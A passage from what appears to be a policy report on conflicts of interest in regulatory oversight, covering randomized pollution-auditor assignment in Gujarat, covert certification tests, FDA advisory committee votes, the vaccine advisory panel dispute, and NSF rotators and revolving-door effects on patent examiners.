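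Accurate assessments improved behaviour only as far as the board was prepared to act on them. The dirtiest plants were the ones that cleaned up, probably because they had the most to fear from an honest report. The board sent closure warnings or cut off the electricity in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded ten times the limit. It did so in fewer than 10 percent of cases where the excess was less than half the limit, and a plant slightly over the limit could expect a letter.

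The researchers tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, using rough figures for the harm from pollution. They also warn that a two-year test may be too short, because back-checkers could eventually start colluding with auditors.

Because plants were assigned at random, the package very likely caused the change in reporting. But the 29 percent figure may not apply to paid auditors elsewhere, since most of these plants were small or medium-sized textile factories, and dozens of audit firms were competing on price for work that the regulator barely read. Duflo and colleagues think the same conflict exists wherever firms hire their own auditors, but they accept that a market with a few large auditors may protect reputations better. They also suggest that assignments in financial auditing might need to last longer than a year because it takes time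 to learn a client's books.

### What the regulator knew by itself

At the same time, the researchers ran a second trial with the board, on its own inspectors. J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* describes a sample of 960 highly polluting plants in three districts. The 481 plants in the treatment group were to have one inspection in the first quarter of the year and a two-in-three chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year. This more than doubled the number of inspections. The extra ones were assigned at random, so the board could not choose where they went.

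Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, report that extra inspections raised compliance only slightly, and that the random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the ones the board chose for itself. When the board had discretion, it inspected half the plants less than once a year, but might inspect those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The researchers used the trial to estimate a model of this behaviour. In their simulations, an inspection that the board assigned reduced pollution by three times as much as a random one.

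The threefold figure comes from the model, so it is less certain than a direct comparison would be. Still, it is good evidence that regulators don't use their discretion mainly to leave friends alone. The board benefited greatly from local knowledge, such as which plants had caused trouble before. But Duflo and colleagues judged its information on plants' pollution to be poor and concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

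The two trials suggest that random checks are better suited to keeping assessors honest than to finding the worst polluters. Checks on assessors should be hard to predict, because an assessor who knows which clients the agency suspects can be truthful about those and lenient about the others. To find the worst polluters, staff who know the industry should choose where to inspect, but an agency with no expertise of its own can only check at random.

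### What became of the reform

Gujarat kept part of the new scheme, making random assignment and fixed fees the rule across the state in January 2015. The board's leadership had approved the scheme in 2012, but the High Court had created the audits and had to agree to any change. J-PAL describes software that matches auditors with plants automatically, so that neither the auditors nor the board's officials can influence the choice. In an April 2020 order, reproduced in the compliance company Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020), the board told industry that it would again allot auditors "through randomization" that year.

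The 2015 guidelines called for auditors' work to be double-checked, according to 3ie, but four years later officials were still reading the reports themselves and had not sent anyone to repeat the measurements. A former official told 3ie that the board had taken up only the suggestions that were "practicable" and kept the rest for later. 3ie suggests that money, staff or the influence of existing auditors may have been obstacles.

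Nobody has tested the scheme Gujarat now has. By the researchers' reasoning, an auditor who faces no back-checks can still take a side payment from the plant, even if a computer matched them. The limited evidence is discouraging. India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), who audits government bodies, examined audit reports on 26 industrial units for 2017 to 2019. According to CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter in a 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, the chimney readings in the audit reports did not match those from the board's inspections or from continuous monitors. Only six of the audit reports calculated a plant's total emissions, and five of those got it wrong. The board had not raised the missing figures with the auditors, and the public could not see the reports.

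A mismatch could run in either direction, so it doesn't prove that auditors were again skewing their readings in the plants' favor. The sample also included power stations and refineries, which are very different from small textile mills. But the mismatch suggests that the board wasn't comparing the auditors' readings with measurements it already had, a check that would have been much cheaper than sending out a second team.

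The board also had fewer people to check the auditors. CAG found that the state had abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts in 2018, while the number of permits the board had granted grew to three and a half times its 2008 level by 2020.

Odisha and Andhra Pradesh held consultations on the scheme but kept a system in which firms certify their own compliance once a year. National rules that India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August 2025 provide for random assignment of auditors and forbid auditors from having other business with the plants they audit. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. They also list audits commissioned by a plant's owner among an auditor's tasks, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that the rules don't address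 the conflict of interest that arises from who pays the auditors. A new agency will certify the auditors and monitor their performance. How much of the Gujarat experiment India has adopted will depend on whether the agency repeats any of the auditors' measurements. Nearly half the posts in the state pollution boards were vacant in March 2025, so there are few spare staff to do this.

### Bogus products and a fictitious hip

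A covert test doesn't need a second measurement, because the tester knows from the start that the product should fail. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, used this method on Energy Star, the government's label for energy-efficient appliances. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy ran the programme together. For its report *Energy Star Program* (2010), GAO set up four fictitious companies and sought labels for 20 products that didn't exist.

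Energy Star approved 15 of the 20 fake products, rejected two and did not respond about the other three. The approved products included a petrol-powered alarm clock about the size of a small generator and a "room air cleaner", pictured in the investigators' submission as a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. Real companies that found two of the fictitious firms on Energy Star's list of partners then asked about buying their products.

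For most products, Energy Star relied on self-certification, asking manufacturers for their energy data without verifying it. Only four of the 20 products needed independent verification. For two of these, Energy Star had named the firm that must do the verifying, and GAO found that the controls worked. For the air cleaner, the investigators got around the requirement by simply declaring that the product met a safety standard. Two products are too few to prove anything about who should choose the verifier, but the result is consistent with what happened in Gujarat.

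Officials at both agencies agreed that the programme depended on manufacturers' own declarations, but said that tests on products already in the shops, and complaints from competitors, kept companies honest. GAO had not examined those later checks, so its test couldn't show whether they worked. The test measured how easily a bad product could be certified, but it gives little indication of how many real labels were false, because that also depends on how many applications are fraudulent. For illustration, if two applications in every 100 were fraudulent, three-quarters of those got through and every honest application passed, about 1.5 percent of labels would be false. With 20 fraudulent applications in every 100, the figure would be almost 16 percent.

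Within weeks, the agencies stopped automatic approval and began asking for laboratory reports. From 2011, manufacturers could no longer self-certify products for Energy Star. They had to have them tested in a recognised laboratory and certified by a third party, and certifiers had to retest a share of the models every year. But manufacturers choose and pay their certifiers, the arrangement that had failed in Gujarat, so the programme now relies heavily on the retests.

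In October 2012 the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph*, a British newspaper, published an undercover investigation of notified bodies, the third-party assessors of medical devices in Europe. Reporters invented a Chinese manufacturer and a new hip replacement, then posed as the company's representatives to seek a CE mark for the hip. The design file described a metal-on-metal joint much like implants that manufacturers had already withdrawn because they shed metal into patients' bodies.

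A notified body in Slovakia was nevertheless prepared to approve the design. The journalists also reported that one certifier's representative told them the certifier was on the side of manufacturers. The test covered only the review of the file, because a company without a factory could not have passed a factory inspection. But a competent reviewer should have recognised the danger from the file.

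The reporters chose whom to approach, so their findings can't be turned into a failure rate for the roughly 80 notified bodies that then certified medical devices. But they do reveal that the most lenient notified body in effect sets the standard for everyone, because one certificate is valid throughout the Union. A determined manufacturer could have found that body even if the other 79 had refused.

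It is hard to say how much the investigation changed, because the European Commission had proposed new device laws a month earlier, after the scandal over the French company PIP's breast implants. From 2013, experts from the Commission and other member states joined national authorities in examining notified bodies, and the Commission recommended that notified bodies visit factories unannounced. The 2017 regulation made such visits compulsory and barred manufacturers from applying to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, but manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies.

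### Bias that auditors don't notice

The Slovak reviewers may have believed that the hip was acceptable. Psychologists have argued for years that paid assessors more often believe their own mistaken judgments than lie outright.

In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman asked volunteers to estimate the value of a fictional company that was up for sale. Some played the seller's auditor and others the buyer's, and all had the same information. Their public valuations favoured their clients. The researchers also asked for private estimates and offered money for accuracy, which removed any reason to favour the client. The private estimates still leaned towards the client, apparently because the volunteers had come to believe their own reports.

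In an earlier article, *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Moore put the gap in private estimates at about 30 percent. They also described an experiment in which professional auditors judged whether ambiguous bookkeeping followed accounting rules. Those who imagined the company had hired them were about 30 percent more likely to approve than those who imagined working for an outside investor. No money changed hands, and the auditors had never met the supposed client.

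These experiments establish cause because they assigned participants to clients at random. They are much weaker evidence of the effect's size, because a volunteer with a fictional client has no licence to lose and no colleague reviewing the file, but also faces no pressure from a real account worth millions.

Duflo and colleagues saw their trial partly as a test of this research. If close ties to a client made honesty psychologically impossible, better incentives shouldn't have helped, but they did. The two sets of findings can still be reconciled. An auditor who invents a reading without visiting the chimney knows what he is doing, so back-checks can deter him. An accountant who has talked herself into a generous valuation sees nothing to correct, so the threat of a penalty may not affect her. Taking away the client's power to hire, as random assignment did in Gujarat, should help with both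 problems.

Back-checks are less useful when the assessor's conclusion is a judgment rather than a measurement. Another team can sample the same chimney ten days later and compare the numbers, but it can only give a second opinion on whether a company has set aside enough for bad debts or whether a new hip is safe enough to implant. If the same client pays for both opinions, they may share the same bias. An agency can have someone without ties to the firm review a sample of files, preferably without seeing the first verdict. It can also submit files with known flaws, as GAO and the journalists did, and count how many the assessors catch, though this works only for flaws that someone already knows how to plant.

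## What advisory committee votes show

An advisory committee's opinion can't be checked by measuring again, as a chimney reading can. But for most committees, anyone can look up who sat on the panel, how it voted and what the agency then did. The best-studied panels advise the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and vote on whether particular drugs should go on sale.

At a typical meeting, the company that makes the drug (its sponsor) and FDA reviewers present the evidence. Members of the public may speak, the committee votes, and the FDA decides later. The voters are mostly doctors and scientists, usually joined by one patient representative and one consumer representative. Many attend only once. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* counts 1,315 voting members at 88 meetings, half of them temporary members whom the FDA had picked for a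 particular meeting.

### Financial ties and votes

Before each meeting, voting members tell the FDA about any shares, consulting fees, research grants or similar interests related to the topic. A member with a financial conflict cannot take part unless the FDA grants a waiver, often because the panel needs that person's knowledge. These disclosures let researchers compare the votes of members with and without ties to the industry.

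*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) examined 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast on individual questions between 1997 and 2011. Compared with members who had no ties, members with a financial tie only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour. For members who sat on an advisory board only for the sponsor, the odds were 4.97 times as high. If 60 percent of members without ties voted for a drug, 69 percent of the first group and 88 percent of the second would do so. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors voted much like members with no ties.

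One would expect that last result from Sobel and Crawford's model, because someone who consults for the whole industry has little to gain from either verdict. A count of members with "industry ties" therefore lumps together people who lean towards the sponsor and people who don't.

The figure of 4.97 doesn't measure the payments' effect on votes, because companies choose their own advisory boards. They probably invite doctors who already think well of the drug, and some of those doctors would have voted for it without being paid. An agency that wants a neutral panel has a reason to leave these doctors out, whether the payments or their existing opinions explain their votes.

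Conflicts of interest may influence individual members' votes without changing a committee's decision. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) found a weak link between some kinds of financial tie and members' votes, but excluding every member with a conflict did not change the outcome at any of the 76 product meetings analysed. A 10–4 majority, for example, would still be a majority without two of its votes. The recount assumes, though, that the other members would have voted the same way if those with conflicts had been absent. If a respected specialist with a conflict persuades three colleagues before the vote, excluding the specialist's vote still leaves those three votes in the count.

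Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. The FDA interpreted the same numbers differently, arguing that a member with a stake in a rival company gains when the panel votes no, so voting yes goes against that member's interest. The FDA then paid a consulting firm, Eastern Research Group, to expand the analysis. The firm's paper, *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009), added panels on medical devices and biological products and extended the data to early 2008. It found no evidence that members tended to vote for their own financial interests.

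Results also change with the definition of a conflict. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found that members with conflicts under the FDA's narrow definition were slightly more likely to vote for approval, while members with ties under a broader definition were significantly less likely to. Members' level of expertise predicted their votes better than either measure of conflict. Members who own shares may have little at stake, since *What's the "Interest" in FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest?* reports that committee meetings barely move the share prices of the companies concerned. This finding is less reassuring about members who work as consultants, because their fees don't depend on the share price.

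Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand (2026), in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and judged the evidence on members' votes to be mixed, but much more consistent on members of the public who speak at meetings. About a quarter of these speakers disclosed a financial conflict, and those who did had between 3.0 and 6.1 times the odds of speaking in the drug's favour. The studies measured what speakers said, not how it affected the panel, which may well discount a patient whose air fare the sponsor paid. However, the panel can do so only if it knows about the payment, and the FDA encourages public speakers to disclose such conflicts but doesn't require it. At 17 meetings on opioids, speakers made a disclosure statement in 109 of 137 presentations, according to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026).

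Patient and consumer representatives do vote, and their ties to industry-funded advocacy groups get less scrutiny under the rules than other kinds of ties. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, found that 38 percent of 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022 included at least one representative who was active in an advocacy group funded by drug companies. At 11 percent of meetings, the representative's group had received money from the sponsor of the drug under review. They did not test whether these representatives voted differently, but they point out that one or two votes can matter when a panel is closely split.

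### What strict conflict rules cost

In 2007 Congress moved toward excluding experts with ties to industry by capping the number of waivers the FDA could grant. Excluding all of them would be the simplest remedy, but FDA staff and former committee members told GAO in 2008 that the agency looked for the same leading experts whom industry sought out to do its research. About 16 percent of participants in the 83 meetings GAO reviewed, from 2004 and 2006, had needed special permission to take part.

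People disagreed about whether the FDA could find experts without conflicts of interest. Eastern Research Group studied 16 panels for the agency and found that more experienced members were more likely to hold waivers for such conflicts. It concluded that panels free of conflicts might not be possible. Public interest groups reanalysed the study and told the FDA that it could easily find qualified people without conflicts, according to FDAnews' *FDA Can Find Unconflicted Advisory Committee Members, Groups Say* (2007). FDAnews' *Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest May Be Unavoidable* reported that the interests were often modest, with a median value of $14,500 among members with waivers.

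Later events favour the consultants. An earlier version of Cooper and Golec's *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees* reports that the law in effect excluded members with financial conflicts and that the average expertise of panels then dropped sharply. Congress removed the cap in 2012, but waivers have stayed rare. GAO found that they never covered more than about 4 percent of participants in any fiscal year from 2015 to 2024. The 17 opioid meetings involved 496 invitations, 15 recusals and one waiver, for a member who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of shares in two competing firms. Those figures leave out experts whom the FDA never invited because it knew about their ties, and those who didn't want to fill in the forms.

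Pham-Kanter's odds allow a rough comparison of the two losses. Suppose that half of all drugs deserve approval and that an expert without ties votes correctly on 70 percent of the good drugs and 70 percent of the bad ones. Suppose that a tie simply multiplies the odds of a yes vote, and that the expert's replacement would have no ties but, knowing a little less, would be right 65 percent of the time.

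| Voter | Backs a good drug | Backs a bad drug | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert without ties | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Expert with a tie to the sponsor only (odds × 1.49) | 78% | 39% | 69% |
| Expert on the sponsor's advisory board (odds × 4.97) | 92% | 68% | 62% |
| Less expert replacement without ties | 65% | 35% | 65% |

On these invented numbers, the panel is better off without the member of the sponsor's advisory board but worse off without the expert who has an ordinary tie. The second result assumes that approving a bad drug is as bad as rejecting a good one. The expert with an ordinary tie backs slightly more bad drugs than the replacement does, so an agency that is much more worried about approving bad drugs might still prefer the replacement. A blanket ban on experts with ties makes most sense where there are plenty of qualified people to choose from. It would do more harm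 in a small field such as frontier AI, where the EU now has its own scientific panel.

As a middle course, the FDA can invite a conflicted expert as a guest speaker, who presents evidence and states their interests but doesn't vote. GAO notes that this requires no formal waiver. The committee still benefits from the expert's knowledge, although the guest can sway the people who vote. The FDA has said that a member's main contribution is to the discussion. GAO also found that the FDA has not published how it decides whether guests or members have financial conflicts. The FDA withdrew its guidance on members in 2019, and as of March 2026 the replacement that Congress required was more than 13 years late.

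### How often the FDA follows the vote

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) compared committee votes from 2008 to 2015 with the FDA's later actions. The FDA went against the vote at 22% of 376 voting meetings, as Fierce Biotech reported in *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds*. When the FDA disagreed with its advisers, it tended to be more cautious than they were about approving new products and new uses, but less willing to act on the safety of products already on sale. Zhang told RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, that the FDA had departed from the vote at 13 of 27 meetings on safety actions. In 12 of those cases, it had not taken a recommended step within a year.

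*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined 409 drug committee meetings held between 2010 and 2021 and found closer agreement. By November 2022, the FDA had acted in line with 262, or 88 percent, of the 298 votes that could be matched to a decision. The study also found the opposite pattern on approvals, with the FDA more willing to approve than its advisers were.

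Much of the conflict between the two studies comes from how long the researchers waited. Zhang and colleagues allowed the FDA one year. Daval and colleagues reported new drugs both ways, and the direction of disagreement reverses:

| Disagreements over new drugs | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel voted yes, FDA had not approved | 22 of 149 | 5 of 147 |
| Panel voted no, FDA had approved | 8 of 66 | 20 of 60 |

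(The later column leaves out eight votes that a second panel vote replaced.) After one year, the FDA looks stricter than its advisers because it is still reviewing drugs they supported. Several years later it looks more lenient, because some companies whose drugs the panel rejected have come back with better evidence. Those approvals don't really overrule the panel, which never saw the new data. The FDA seldom asked panels to vote again, but it approved the drug all eight times it did. For safety votes, Daval and colleagues found that the FDA had eventually followed 23 of 26, so some of the inaction Zhang and colleagues recorded was probably delay.

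In the theory of advice, a shrewd agency gives less weight to conflicted advisers. Zhang and colleagues found no link between conflicts on a panel and whether the FDA departed from its vote, but the agency was more likely to disagree with a divided panel. That fits an agency that treats a narrow vote as weak evidence and gives little weight to advisers' conflicts. But the 2007 law had removed many conflicted members before most of the meetings studied, so the FDA had few badly conflicted panels to discount.

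### Why agreement does not prove quality

Daval and colleagues offer more than one explanation for the high rate of agreement. The panel may persuade the FDA, or it may predict what the FDA was already going to do after hearing from the agency's own reviewers. The FDA could also arrange a panel to get the answer it wants, by choosing sympathetic temporary members or wording the question to favor that answer.

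At the 88 meetings from 2017 to 2021, the majority vote of temporary members matched the FDA's later action 87.5 percent of the time, compared with 80.7 percent for permanent members. The difference could easily be due to chance. It would also appear if temporary members knew more about the disease.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the FDA keeps real authority because its staff study every application before the panel sees it. When the FDA follows the vote, it usually could have refused. An agency with no reviewers of its own might follow its advisers every time because it depends on them. The FDA's agreement rate is therefore weak evidence of how much influence a similar panel would have elsewhere.

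The FDA and its advisers can also agree and turn out to be wrong. A panel voted against the weight-loss drug lorcaserin in 2010, a second panel voted for it in 2012, and the FDA approved it that year. In 2020 the manufacturer withdrew it at the FDA's request, after a large trial found more cancers among people who took it. Lorcaserin counts as a case of agreement in the statistics. Its withdrawal doesn't prove that the second panel judged badly, because nobody had the trial's results in 2012.

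To measure the quality of panels' decisions directly, researchers would need to know which drugs deserved approval. *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024) instead estimates accuracy using a statistical model of how panel members learn from one another, fitted to transcripts of meetings. It estimates that discussion makes the panels' decisions significantly more accurate. This is the best available argument that a meeting adds something that a postal ballot of the same experts would not. But the result depends on the model's assumptions about how members vote, because the researchers infer accuracy from the model rather than observing it. The paper also compares panels that talk with panels that don't, so it doesn't show how either would compare with the FDA's reviewers working alone.

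### Fewer questions for the panels

The FDA kept following its panels' advice but consulted them less often. Daval and colleagues counted 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in each of 2020 and 2021. They cite an earlier study in which the share of newly approved drugs that a panel had reviewed fell from over half in 2010 to 6 percent in 2021.

Measuring from 2010 exaggerates the fall somewhat, because that year was probably a high point. Lurie and colleagues put the share at 21 percent in 2001. The 2007 law required the FDA to refer each new kind of drug to a panel or explain why it hadn't, which may account for the rise between 2001 and 2010. Six percent is still very low compared with either year.

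Meetings take a lot of work to prepare for, and Daval and colleagues suggest that the FDA may have become more selective about holding them, or may now rely more on its own reviews and on industry experts. They give less weight to the pandemic as an explanation, since panels could meet online. The rate of disagreement held fairly steady, though one might expect it to have risen if the FDA had kept only the hardest cases for its panels.

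A less flattering possibility is that the FDA avoids consulting a panel when it might not like its advice. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the research, interprets the decline as a sign that the agency is strategic about when it seeks outside advice. Overruling a panel in public can provoke a backlash. Three panel members resigned after the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2021 despite a nearly unanimous vote against it.

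Among drugs that won approval, Daval and colleagues found that the median wait after a committee vote was 74 days if the vote was favourable and 700 days if it was unfavourable. Neither figure measures the delay that a meeting causes, because drugs with weak evidence would have waited longer anyway. The FDA normally works to the same target date whether or not it calls a panel, so the main burden of a meeting is probably staff time rather than delay.

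In 2025 the FDA's leaders considered dropping panels for individual drugs. George Tidmarsh, then head of its drug centre, called them redundant and "a tremendous amount of work", though he later seemed to retreat from the idea. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports that the investment bank Jefferies counted seven meetings that year, against an average of 12 a year from 2021 to 2024. The FDA went against the vote after three of the seven, approving two drugs that panels had opposed and rejecting one that a panel had supported. Jefferies had put the rate of disagreement at 16 percent for 2020 to 2024. At that rate, three or more disagreements in seven would happen by chance about one time in eleven, so the jump to 43 percent is weak evidence of a change in attitude.

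The quality of the panels may also have suffered. An FDA insider told BioSpace that a hiring freeze had stopped the agency from recruiting temporary members with expertise in the cancers discussed at a May 2025 meeting. That summer the FDA also held "expert panels" on antidepressants in pregnancy and on hormone treatment for menopause. Critics called these panels one-sided, and FDA officials told GAO that the Federal Advisory Committee Act doesn't cover such panels.

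Votes on individual products resumed in 2026. In June, a panel unanimously backed a Moderna flu vaccine that the FDA had at first declined to review (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). In late July, panels opposed a cell therapy for a muscle-wasting disease (Fidler, 2026, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*) and supported a melanoma drug that the FDA had rejected twice (Gardner, 2026, *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel*). FDA scientists still had concerns about the melanoma drug, so panels don't always agree with the agency's staff. These votes are too few to calculate a meaningful agreement rate.

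*FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) reported another, more troubling vote that July, in which a panel narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides despite little evidence that they were safe or effective. The vote was a victory for the agenda of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., whose department includes the FDA.

### The vaccine committee

Kennedy had already gone much further with a committee outside the FDA, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get which vaccines. In 2025 Kennedy, a longtime opponent of vaccines, dismissed all 17 of the committee's independent experts and appointed replacements. The new members voted to weaken the recommendations on hepatitis B vaccine for newborns and on COVID-19 shots. In January 2026 the CDC also cut the number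 of vaccines it recommends for every child.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On March 16, 2026, federal judge Brian Murphy ruled that Kennedy's appointments broke the statutory requirement of balance and that he had picked "distinctly unqualified" people. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that Murphy barred 13 appointees from serving, set aside the committee's votes and blocked the CDC's cuts. The government appealed only the ban on the appointees.

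This case doesn't fit the usual account of capture, because vaccine makers had nothing to gain from it. The pressure came from the politician who appoints the committee. Rules on financial conflicts do little to prevent that, because they cover who pays a member but not whether the member knows the subject. The committee's own members were best placed to object, but they had lost their seats.

The balance rule did give outsiders a way to challenge the appointments, but a clumsy one. The rule doesn't define balance, and a judge can block bad appointments more easily than supply good ones. At a hearing on October 6, 2026, the chief judge of the appeals court, David Barron, said that Murphy's order didn't explain the legal authority for blocking the appointees. The government's lawyer argued that Kennedy couldn't rebuild the committee while any new choice might also be blocked.

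Meanwhile, the committee had too few members to issue recommendations. By the time of the hearing, it had not met since Murphy's order and had cancelled two meetings. A third, planned for later in October, seemed likely to be cancelled too. In November, *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026), in the Infectious Diseases Society of America's IDSA Reporter, quoted advice to check other sources before believing what the CDC publishes.

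## What staff records show about detailees and the revolving door

There is little direct evidence on how detailees affect an agency's decisions. They cast no public votes, and the US government doesn't know how many it has. GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) compared the central personnel database with four agencies' own records. The Department of Energy had taken in 53 people on loan between fiscal year 2016 and June 2019, but the database showed one. GAO recommended that the government's personnel office, OPM, start collecting full numbers. OPM disagreed, calling this an unnecessary burden on agencies.

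Most of what researchers know about detailees comes from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which awards research grants and isn't a regulator. The data on officials who leave an agency for industry are much better, and they help show how the prospect of a job affects judgment.

### How many people agencies borrow, and at what price

Staff loans are rare in most agencies. GAO picked four that seemed likely to use them often: Defense, Energy, NASA and the General Services Administration. At each, new detailees made up less than 1 percent of the civilian workforce in any year. Officials said that staff in many offices had never heard of the scheme. Energy officials added that some candidates had turned down assignments because of the restrictions they would face afterwards.

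NSF is the exception. Its detailees, called rotators, made up about 12 percent of its staff between 2008 and 2017, according to GAO's *National Science Foundation* (2018). In November 2017 they held a third of the executive posts in its scientific directorates. Others worked as programme directors, who choose outside reviewers and recommend which proposals to fund.

The NSF inspector general's *Audit of Cost Associated with NSF's Use of Intergovernmental Personnel Act Assignees* (2013) estimated that 184 rotators cost $6.7 million a year more than permanent staff, or about $36,000 each. Less than half of that was salary, and most of the rest went on benefits, living expenses near Washington and trips home to keep up their research. The auditors counted the extra salary of rotators who earned more than the permanent average but did not subtract the savings from those who earned less, so the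 salary figure is probably too high. On the other hand, they left out the work of replacing rotators every few years.

Much of the extra money went to people NSF could not have hired on the federal pay scale. NSF matches a rotator's university salary, and in 2017, 63 of its 162 rotators earned more than the $187,000 limit for senior federal executives. More than half of them worked in computing or engineering.

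The borrowing agency usually pays most of the cost. In fiscal year 2017 NSF began requiring universities to cover 10 percent of a new rotator's pay and benefits, and 54 of the first 55 rotators' employers did so. NASA had set a similar goal in 2008 but dropped it two years later because most of the universities it worked with couldn't share the cost. Paying nearly the full cost saves an agency less money, but it also leaves the agency less obligated to the employer that lends the staff.

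Officials at all four agencies told GAO that they could bring in a detailee faster than they could hire an employee or a contractor, though this was only their impression. The agencies mostly approached people they already worked with instead of advertising. This probably accounts for much of the time saved, but it also favours people who already get on with the agency. Some loans are small. The Army Corps of Engineers, for example, borrowed a professor as needed for camouflage research.

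### What rotators add, and what they take home

The best evidence that detailees change an agency's decisions comes from *The new needs friends* (Lampraki, Kolympiris and colleagues, 2023). It found that NSF's detailees, called rotators, selected more novel research proposals than permanent programme directors did, and that permanent staff who worked with rotators began to select more novel proposals too. The two groups divide up proposals by subject but otherwise more or less arbitrarily, so rotators shouldn't receive more novel proposals to begin with. Most permanent programme directors had published nothing since joining NSF. Lampraki and colleagues argue that rotators choose differently because, as active researchers, they understand new methods better and know more people who can review them.

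Novelty is only a rough measure of quality. A grant agency can fund some projects that will probably fail, because each failure costs it one grant. A safety regulator that became more receptive to novel products might approve more good ones but also more dangerous ones. The rotators' influence on their colleagues is more relevant to regulators, because it suggests that a borrowed specialist can bring permanent staff up to date.

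The lender also gains knowledge. In *Learning by Seconding*, Kolympiris, Hoenen and Klein compared the colleagues of returning rotators with similar scientists elsewhere, before and after the return. The rotators' colleagues later raised considerably more money from NSF. In *The value of insiders as mentors*, Hoenen and Kolympiris (2020) found that new assistant professors also benefited within two years of a rotator's return.

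Kolympiris and colleagues attribute the gains to knowledge rather than favouritism. Rotators told the researchers that they steered colleagues towards well-funded topics, helped them frame proposals and explained the process. Such help is harmless enough if it improves proposals. But a manufacturer's laboratory that lent an engineer to a safety agency could learn in the same way what the agency's reviewers look for and tend to miss, which would give it an advantage over its competitors.

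When a detailee leaves, the agency has to start again with somebody new. In *Is NSF Properly Managing its Rotating Staff?*, Lerner (2015), then the inspector general of the National Science Foundation (NSF), told Congress that turnover there was almost constant, especially among its leaders. Lerner also found that some rotating staff thought they could bind their successors to unwritten funding decisions.

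NSF's main remedy is to pair rotators with permanent staff. In 2017 rotators led six of its seven scientific directorates, each with a permanent employee as deputy. One programme director told GAO that a rotator without such a partner had an inefficient first year as a result. Pairing makes sense, but an agency that borrows experts because it has none of its own can't do it. By 2018, almost half a century after it began using rotators, NSF had not fully evaluated what they contributed.

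### A conflict that several checks missed

The rules subject detailees to much the same conflict-of-interest checks as permanent staff. Lerner described one case in which the checks failed repeatedly. A rotator arrived at NSF in March 2012 from an institution that wanted NSF grants, and nobody wrote a plan for managing the conflict. She took the required ethics course on the last day of December, after nine months on the job and several reminders. She also handled proposals that came with letters of support from her own institution, including one she had written herself.

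When NSF's ethics official raised concerns, the rotator's supervisor assured managers there was no sign of bias. The supervisor had not yet heard from the independent reviewer, who saw little justification for the award. A second reviewer found no favouritism, but did so without being told about the rotator's conflicts of interest. After learning of them, that reviewer said NSF should not have made the award.

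The last safeguard failed after she left. For a year after they leave, rotators may not discuss their own proposals with NSF staff, and a warning appears beside their identification number. During that year, her institution applied for $14 million for a project she would lead. The application used a new number, which carried no warning. Lerner could not establish who had created the number, but apparently someone inside the agency had.

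This case shows that written rules are weak protection when the people enforcing them would rather not disturb a colleague, but it involved only one rotator in one division, so it doesn't show how common such failures are. NSF OIG's *Audit of NSF's Vetting Process* (2023), a later audit of how NSF vets its rotators, made five more recommendations, including making sure that problems found during vetting reach someone who can resolve them.

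### Going easy or showing off

Permanent officials often leave for the industry they oversaw, and economists have two theories about how that prospect affects their work. One is that officials go easy on firms that might hire them, as in De Chiara and Schwarz's model of implied job offers. The other is that officials are strict, because strictness demonstrates skill and knowledge that private employers will pay for. The theories predict opposite behaviour before the move, so researchers can test them by linking officials' decisions to their later jobs.

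In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked just over a million US patent applications to the examiner who decided each one, and used registers of licensed patent practitioners to see where examiners went next. Examiners who leave for private practice mostly join law firms that file applications for inventors, often for much higher pay. Supervisors have to approve junior examiners' decisions but rarely look closely. The patent office distributes applications more or less at random within narrow technical units, so examiners can't easily pick a favoured firm's strongest cases.

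Examiners granted between 12.6 and 17.6 percent more patents to firms that later hired them. The lower figure accounts for each examiner's general leniency and each firm's success with other examiners, so neither lenient examiners nor firms with unusually good applications can explain it.

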